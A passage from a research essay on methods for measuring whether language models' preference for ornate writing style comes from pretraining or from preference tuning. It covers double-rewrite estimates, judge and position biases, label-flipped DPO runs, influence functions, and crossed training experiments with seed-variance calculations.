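Suppose a judge gives a human-written ornate story 6.5, a model's plain rewrite 7.0, and the model's rewrite of that plain version back into ornate prose 7.8. Comparing the original with the plain rewrite, ornate prose appears to lower the score by 0.5. Comparing the two rewrites, it raises the score by 0.8. The two ornate versions differ by 1.3 because of the rewriting model's other habits.

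If the original is plain, the model instead makes it ornate and then plain again, and the researcher subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. Reber and colleagues recommend keeping the two cases separate, because adding a quality to texts that lack it may have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it. For example, removing ornament from a story built around it might lower a judge's score more than adding similes to a plain story raises it.

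They tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. Starting a film review with a vowel should hardly change a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, 30% of the words had typos and the review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute a loss of 2.0 to the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the other estimates moved further from zero as typos increased.

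For widely used reward models, comparing answers with and without a feature gave much larger effects for length and complexity than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Longer answers in ordinary data often differ from shorter ones in other ways, and a reward model may be responding to those differences.

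The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriting model's side effects are the same in both directions. This could easily be false for fiction. A model may add a new memory or a sick mother when it makes a story ornate, but only cut when it makes one plain. The added content would then count as an effect of style. The second assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the score in either style. If a judge gives higher scores for a tidy ending only in ornate stories, the ending's effect won't cancel.

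The rewriting model also writes both of the compared texts, so the test measures how a judge responds to GPT-4o's ornate prose, which may not be much like Woolf's. Repeating the test with a second rewriting model would show how much this matters, and a smaller set of versions by human writers would be better still. No one seems to have used the method on short stories, though Reber and colleagues tried it on film reviews and assistants' answers. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since they rewrote about 25,000 reviews twice for roughly $60.

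### Judges, labels, order and encoders

A panel should include several kinds of judge: expert and lay readers, reward models, and LLM judges from different developers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a fully crossed panel to look for judges that favour models from their own family, and no judge scores its own output. Suppose judge A gives stories from its own family 7.6 and stories from judge B's family 7.0, while judge B gives the same two sets 7.3 and 7.1. Judge A favours its own family's stories by 0.6, and judge B favours them by 0.2. The 0.2 may be a real difference in quality. The remaining 0.4 is the two judges' combined bias towards their own families, and it doesn't change if one judge is stricter overall.

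Averaging over a panel of judges removes only the biases that its members don't share. If every LLM judge overrates mood, the average does too, and it looks more trustworthy because the judges agree. The results for English scripts in *Beyond Correctness* are a reason to be cautious about this. *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models that function like them, so choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee different preferences.

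Scores are especially hard to interpret when the judge was also used in training. If a researcher evaluated Olmo 3's stories with Qwen3 32B, which graded answers during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a high score might only show that the training had worked.

Human and model judges should not see who wrote a text, because knowing can bias their judgment. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines this bias in how both judge literary style. Hiding the author may not be enough, because readers can sometimes recognise machine prose by its style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which has much the same design as Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, therefore set out in advance to check whether readers' quality judgments track how detectable a text is as AI. Evaluators can also ask readers afterwards who they think wrote each text, then analyse the wrong guesses.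 If readers give lower scores to human stories that they mistake for a machine's, part of their judgment is about authorship.

LLM judges can change their choice when the same two answers swap places. The simplest remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge adds 0.3 to whichever story comes first, each story gets the bonus once and it cancels out. For long lists, such as Jung and colleagues' 200 options, using a new random order in every run cancels the effect of position on average.

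A style encoder, a model that turns a text's style into numbers, can bias an evaluation because it detects some differences in style and misses others. An encoder trained mostly on web prose may separate two forum users by their punctuation but place two novelists close together. If such an encoder rates a language model's stories as similar, they may still differ in ways it can't detect.

The crossed stories can test whether the encoder measures style. It should place the two plain stories closer together than the plain and ornate versions of one plot. If it does the opposite, it is measuring subject matter. The researcher can also use novels to test whether the encoder matches passages by the same author on different subjects as reliably as it matches posts by the same web user. Simple counts of commas or dialogue markers provide another check. Li and colleagues found a smaller loss of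 variety with such counts than with their style embeddings, so the size of the loss depended on how they measured it.

### A clean measurement has no date on it

Suppose an evaluation takes all these precautions and finds that a model writes ornately from 70% of outlines, compared with 40% for human writers. The model could have learned the habit from novels in its pretraining data, from example answers by GPT-4.1, or from a reward model that gave higher scores to the style the judges prefer. The evaluation can't show which training stage produced the habit, because the crossed design only separates style from plot, and the double rewrite only separates style from the side effects of rewriting.

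Running the test on every checkpoint would help show when the habit appeared, but not why. Even an exact match between a model's preference and a judge's wouldn't show that one caused the other, because both could have learned it from the same web pages.

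## Which training experiments would separate the causes?

Researchers have to compare models whose training differs in a known way to find out which stage causes a habit. The easiest experiment uses checkpoints that developers have already released. Repeating preference tuning with different data gives stronger evidence, and changing the pretraining text as well gives the strongest. The table lists each hypothesis's predictions for the preference in *Style over Story*, where "lean" means choosing style options more often than chance.

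| Experiment | Pretraining causes the lean | Post-training causes it | Post-training amplifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every checkpoint in every prompt format | The base model leans about as much as later checkpoints | The base model has no lean in any format, but a later checkpoint does | The base model leans slightly, and later checkpoints lean more |
| Keep the base model and change the preference data | The lean hardly changes | The lean follows the preference labels and disappears when they are neutral about style | The lean follows the labels, but a slight one remains when they are neutral |
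| Cross two pretraining mixes with two preference sets | Only the pretraining mix matters | Only the preference set matters | Both matter, and style-favouring preferences add more after style-rich pretraining |

### The selection task on every checkpoint

A researcher could run Jung and colleagues' selection task on Olmo 3's base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints without training anything. A base model may not return a usable list of 20 picks, so showing two options at a time and comparing the probabilities of the two answers is better.

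Each prompt would describe a story, offer a style option labelled A and a content option labelled B, and stop just before the answer. The score would be ln(P(A)/P(B)), the log-odds of choosing style over content. Scoring the labels is safer than scoring the option sentences, because a model gives a long or unusual sentence a low probability whether or not it suits the story.

As with LLM judges, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the two scores cancels any preference for the first position.

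Pairing 50 style options with 150 content options gives 7,500 pairs, or 15,000 prompts in both orders. Testing four checkpoints in three formats would take 180,000 short prompts, a modest job for a 7-billion-parameter model. With pairs, the model also doesn't have to fit 20 choices into one story, a requirement that may have favoured mood options in the original task. The researcher should check that A and B together receive most of the probability, because if they receive only 2%, their ratio describes answers the model would almost never give.

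The three formats would be raw text, few-shot and assistant-style. The raw version could look like a page from a writing guide that stops just before the author names a choice. The few-shot version adds some completed examples, half of which should favor style and half content, since a base model tends to copy the pattern in its prompt. The assistant-style version presents the choice as a user's request, followed by the beginning of a chatbot's reply.

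Suppose the base model's log-odds for style are 0.1 with raw text and 0.6 with the assistant-style prompt, while the SFT model's are 0.5 and 1.0. The usual comparison, between the base model with raw text and the SFT model with a chat prompt, gives a difference of 0.9. With all four numbers, a researcher can attribute 0.5 of that difference to the format and 0.4 to the training. If the base model had reached 1.0 with the assistant-style prompt, SFT would have added nothing in that format.

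Li and colleagues ran part of this design by giving their base model two formats. For *The New Yorker*, adding an instruction made conflict rarer in the base model's text but surprise and curiosity more common, whereas DPO made both rarer. So changing the format can do more than strengthen or weaken the effect of training.

No format suits every checkpoint equally well. If the results differ between formats, the researcher should report them separately, because an average would hide the difference.

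A clear jump at DPO would show when the lean appeared but not why. Finding that out requires new training runs.

### Changing the preference data

In this experiment, every run starts from the same SFT checkpoint and uses the same prompts, number of pairs and training settings. Each pair contains two plans or stories for the same prompt, one with a rich style and a weak plot, the other with a plain style and a strong plot.

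One run marks the stylish answer as better in most pairs. A second run swaps every label, so it favours content but trains on exactly the same texts. In the formula for preference tuning, swapping the labels reverses the sign of the reward difference. If d is the shift that the style-favouring labels cause, then

log-odds with style-favouring labels = log-odds before preference tuning + d,

log-odds with content-favouring labels = log-odds before preference tuning − d.

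Suppose the two models choose style 78% and 39% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.27 and −0.45. Their average is 0.41, so the model already chose style about 60% of the time before preference tuning. The effect of the preferences is half their difference, or 0.86.

Real training may not be this symmetrical. Style-favouring labels may raise the lean more than content-favouring labels lower it, which would fit the amplification hypothesis. Fortier and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they added metaphors to SFT data, and training instilled common images more easily than strange ones.

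A third run assigns the labels by coin toss. Neither kind of answer then wins more often, so the SFT model is already optimal. Any change in this run comes from the process of training on these pairs, and the researcher can subtract it from the other results.

The most useful comparison may be with a style-balanced set of answer pairs, in which one answer is better but style gives no clue to which. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) defines this condition by how often someone who saw only a single stylistic feature could pick out the preferred answer, guessing when both answers have the feature or neither does. In a balanced set, that accuracy is 50% for every stylistic feature.

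When one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the accuracy is

½ + ½ × |p_preferred − p_rejected|,

where each p is the share of that model's answers with the feature. If 60% of the preferred stories and 20% of the rejected ones open with the weather, the feature alone identifies the preferred story 70% of the time.

Curci and colleagues also show that a dataset can look balanced overall but be unbalanced within each kind of writing. Suppose hushed prose is 40 points more common in the preferred stories but 40 points less common in the preferred essays. With equal numbers of each, the best guess at which text was preferred, based only on whether the prose is hushed, is right 50% of the time overall but 70% of the time within stories and within essays. A model can tell a story from an essay, so it could still learn to write hushed stories. A researcher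 studying fiction therefore has to balance the stories separately.

Checking one feature at a time also misses combinations. Suppose every preferred story has either similes or a hushed tone but not both, while every rejected story has both or neither. Each feature could then appear in half of each group, even though the two together identify the preferred story. A classifier trained on all the style features at once and tested on held-out pairs would detect this.

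### What happens with real preference data

To test how much the choice of answers matters, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset and replaced all its answers. The original dataset, made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, had answers from many models, ranked by an LLM judge. In each new version, a larger model wrote every preferred answer and a smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected answer.

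DPO on the original data raised OLMo 2's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points, while DPO on the single-pair versions of the data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models were trained on data from two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. Three got worse, and the rest stayed about the same or improved much less than with the original data. Adding more generators recovered part of the loss for most models tested, even without a judge.

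They attribute the poor results to models learning stylistic differences between the generators as a shortcut. This matters for Olmo 3 because some of its preference data came from one of the pairs they tested, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. But replacing the generators changes correctness and difficulty along with style, and none of the benchmarks involved fiction. The results show that the source of the answers matters a great deal, and style is a plausible reason.

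*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* swapped the preferred and rejected answers, as the content-favouring run would, though it measured agreement with the user. *Aligning to What?* (2025) covers another part of the design by measuring social bias after DPO on two preference datasets, one from Anthropic and one from the OLMo project, and by comparing DPO on Llama 3 with DPO on Mistral. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed reward models by adding flipped pairs to the training data, so an experiment on writing would still have to train a language model with those rewards.

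### How strong should the preference be?

Training a model on a single dataset that strongly favours one style would show whether an extreme preference can change the model. Preferences in commercial data are probably weaker, so the experiment should include datasets that favour the style to different degrees.

If a share q of otherwise equal pairs favours style, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of ln(q/(1 − q)). Dividing this by β gives the shift in log-odds. With β at 0.1 and a model that starts with no lean, the optimum is:

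| Pairs that favour style | Shift in log-odds | Style choices after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 52% | 0.80 | 69% |
| 55% | 2.01 | 88% |

The useful range is therefore close to 50%. If every pair favours style, the reward difference has no upper limit, and the result depends mostly on when the developer stops training. Real models may fall well short of these optima, which is another reason to measure the curve.

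A steady rise along this range would be much better evidence of causation than one large difference. A flat line would mean that preferences of realistic strength don't matter, at least with these settings. It wouldn't prove that pretraining is responsible, because every run shares the same SFT stage. To test that stage, the researcher would have to vary the example answers too, perhaps by having two different teachers answer the same requests.

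### Removing the suspected examples

A developer who suspects that certain examples cause a preference can remove them and train again. For Olmo 3's preference for lighthouses, the examples to remove would be the stories in which Hamilton and Mimno found core words. There are 2,092 of these stories in the SFT data, 548 in the DPO data and 370 in the reinforcement-learning data.

Removing the stories from one stage at a time would reveal more than removing them all at once. If the 548 DPO examples matter most, removing them should make lighthouses much rarer even with the SFT stories left in. A control run should remove the same number of other stories of similar length and source, because any smaller dataset may produce a slightly different model. If the developer removes the SFT stories, they would also have to repeat DPO and reinforcement learning, since both start from the changed model.

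Even if the model kept writing about lighthouses after the removal, post-training could still be the cause. The model might have learned to prefer gentle, old-fashioned settings from stories that contain none of the eleven words, and that preference could lead it to lighthouses. Testing this would require removing all stories with such settings, which are harder to define than a list of words.

Influence functions offer a cheaper way to choose what to remove. They estimate how the result would change without one training example, using the model that already exists. If f is the measured log-odds for style, L(z) is the training loss on example z and n is the number of examples, then

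change in f after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The two gradients describe how f and the loss on z respond to small changes in the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. For DPO, z is a preference pair, so the estimate covers the contrast between the two answers. The method assumes that removing z changes the model only slightly, and H is so large for a language model that researchers have to approximate it. The method is best for ranking candidate examples before retraining the model without them.

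### Crossing pretraining with preferences

None of these experiments changes the pretraining text. To measure its effect and the effect of preferences together, a researcher would train four kinds of model, one for each combination of two pretraining mixes (ordinary and style-rich) and two preference sets. Both mixes should contain the same amount of fiction on similar subjects. Having a chatbot rewrite one set of stories in a richer style would make the mixes easy to match, but would also put an aligned model's style into the pretraining data.

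Suppose the four models choose style options at these rates, with log-odds in brackets:

| | Style-balanced preferences | Style-favouring preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining mix | 50% (0) | 70% (0.85) |
| Style-rich pretraining mix | 60% (0.41) | 85% (1.73) |

The style-rich mix alone adds 0.41 to the log-odds of choosing style, and the style-favouring preferences alone add 0.85. If the two effects were additive, the model with both would have log-odds of 1.25 and choose style 78% of the time. It chooses style 85% of the time, and the extra 0.48 in log-odds (calculated before rounding) is the interaction.

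These invented results don't fit any of the three hypotheses in its pure form. The preferences create a lean in a model that had none, so they do more than amplify an existing one. They also amplify, since they add more to the style-rich model (1.33 compared with 0.85).

The interaction also means that the share of the lean due to alignment has no single value. The preferences add 0.85 with the ordinary mix, or 49% of the full 1.73, and 1.33 with the style-rich mix, or 77%. Both figures are correct, but they describe the effect of the same preferences on different models. Averaging them gives 63%, which splits the interaction equally between the two causes, a convention that no measurement could show to be right.

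A developer can decide what to change without working out each cause's share of the lean. For the model at 85%, switching to balanced preferences lowers the rate by 25 points, and switching to the ordinary mix lowers it by 15. These reductions add up to 40 points, though the model is only 35 points above chance, because each change also removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale, so the researcher should choose the scale in advance. If the last model had chosen style 80% of the time, the effects would have added up exactly in percentage points but not in log-odds. Log-odds suit this experiment because the preference-tuning formula adds the reward to the log-odds. If all four models trained to the optimum on the same pairs, with the same reward for style, the formula would predict no interaction. An interaction of 0.48 would therefore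 suggest that real training differs from the formula, perhaps because a model that already writes in a rich style learns the preference from fewer pairs.

All four models also need the same SFT examples. If those examples have a strong style, they could erase the stylistic differences produced by the pretraining mixes before preference tuning begins. Also testing the models right after SFT would show whether this happened.

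Continued pretraining would take less compute than training each model from scratch. The researcher would train copies of one existing base model further, each on a different mix of text. This measures the effect of the added text, but it can't remove what the model learned from the original corpus.

### A crossed experiment on cognitive biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a crossed experiment of this kind on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described by its survival rate to the same treatment described by its death rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which fix the random elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples.

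They then tested whether the models' bias scores clustered more by base model or by instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are tight and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The three groupings ranked in the same order for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned.

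This is good evidence that something about the base model matters more than the choice between these datasets. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlap heavily. The base models also differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so the corpus may not be the reason. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA for the main runs and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which could have weakened the effect of the instruction data. The Llama and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned, which partly addresses the concern about LoRA.

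The experiment did not cover style or preference tuning, and a style may be easier to change than a reasoning bias. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora but called it "costly and unrealistic". Such pretraining is more realistic for small models, as Luo and colleagues' historical model shows.

### How many training runs are enough?

Asking one model 10,000 questions gives a precise estimate for that model, but it doesn't show how much retraining it with another seed would change the result. The change can be large. Itzhak and colleagues found that some seeds gave a bias score near zero where others gave a much higher one. Even after they averaged three seeds, the scores had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned models.

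Suppose the log-odds for style vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. An interaction combines four averages, so with n runs per combination its standard error is 0.4/√n. With one run per combination, the standard error is 0.40, and an interaction of 0.48 could easily be noise. With three, it is 0.23, barely small enough to detect an interaction of that size. Narrowing the 95% interval to about ±0.2 would take 16 runs per combination, or 64 in all.

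The experiment also needs multiple seeds at the stage being tested. Sixteen preference-tuning runs from one base model repeat the preference tuning but include only one pretraining run. Estimating the effect of the corpus requires repeating pretraining, which uses most of the compute.

A claim about language models in general also requires testing several model families. Li and colleagues found that stylistic variety fell after post-training in some families and rose in others, so the result for Olmo 3 can't be generalized to all of them. Testing six families with a few seeds each would support a general claim better than testing one family with 60 seeds.

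Claims that a stage has no effect, such as Mahapatra's about alignment, need an equivalence test. If effects smaller than 0.2 in log-odds (the difference between choosing a style 50% and 55% of the time) count as negligible, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. An estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 passes, since its interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. The same estimate with a standard error of 0.3 fails, even though it would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

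### Chat text and model size

A base model could also pick up the style preference from chatbot text in its pretraining data. Testing Luo and colleagues' historical model would avoid this problem, but finding no preference would be hard to interpret, because old books differ from the modern web in many other ways.

A more controlled test would be to pretrain the same model on modern text with different amounts of chatbot writing, such as none, 0.1% and 1%. If the style preference grew with the amount of chatbot writing, part of what looks like a pretraining effect would come from the alignment of earlier chatbots, passed on through their writing in the corpus.

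Most researchers can afford such experiments only with small models, and the results may not hold for large ones. A model with 400 million parameters may not understand the choice between two story options, and would then show no preference for that reason alone. The test should therefore include some easy pairs in which one option contradicts the story. If a model can't reject the contradiction, its style choices are weak evidence of whether it has a style preference.

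The preference for style could also shrink as models improve. In *Style over Story*, the three models that reason before answering picked style least often, so a small model might exaggerate the effect. But Hamilton and Mimno report that large and small models of the same family share their storytelling habits, though they give no figures. Running the crossed experiment at 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters would show whether the effects change with size over that range, but we would still be guessing about much larger commercial models.

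### What can outsiders say about closed models?

Outsiders can't run any of these experiments in full on a closed commercial model. The six models in *Style over Story* all lean towards style, but their agreement gives little reason to prefer either pretraining or post-training as the explanation. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(agreement | pretraining) ÷ P(agreement | post-training).

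Different companies' models are likely to agree whether their style preferences come from pretraining or from alignment, since the companies use much the same web text and may also post-train on similar preferences and example answers. If the probability of agreement were, say, 0.9 under the pretraining explanation and 0.8 under the alignment explanation, seeing agreement would move even odds only to 53:47. Adding more commercial models wouldn't help much, because their agreement could be explained in the same two ways.

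Differences between closed models are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5 picked style options 35% less often than GPT-4.1, but OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data, the post-training or both. Chakrabarty and Dhillon changed GPT-4o's style by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's service, but fine-tuning a closed model this way can't show where its original style came from.

An evaluator can fairly report what a named model version did on a given date, along with the exact prompts, the number of runs and a comparison with chance or with human writers. Jung and colleagues warn that companies may change or withdraw the versions used in the study, so the evaluator should also keep the raw answers. Results from open models can support the claim that a certain kind of training can produce the habit, but claiming that it did so in a particular commercial model requires evidence about that model's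 training.

The company could supply much of that evidence without releasing any weights. It could run the selection task on its own checkpoints in all three prompt formats and publish the average for each checkpoint and format. Readers would have to trust the company's report, but they would learn whether the base model already had the preference.
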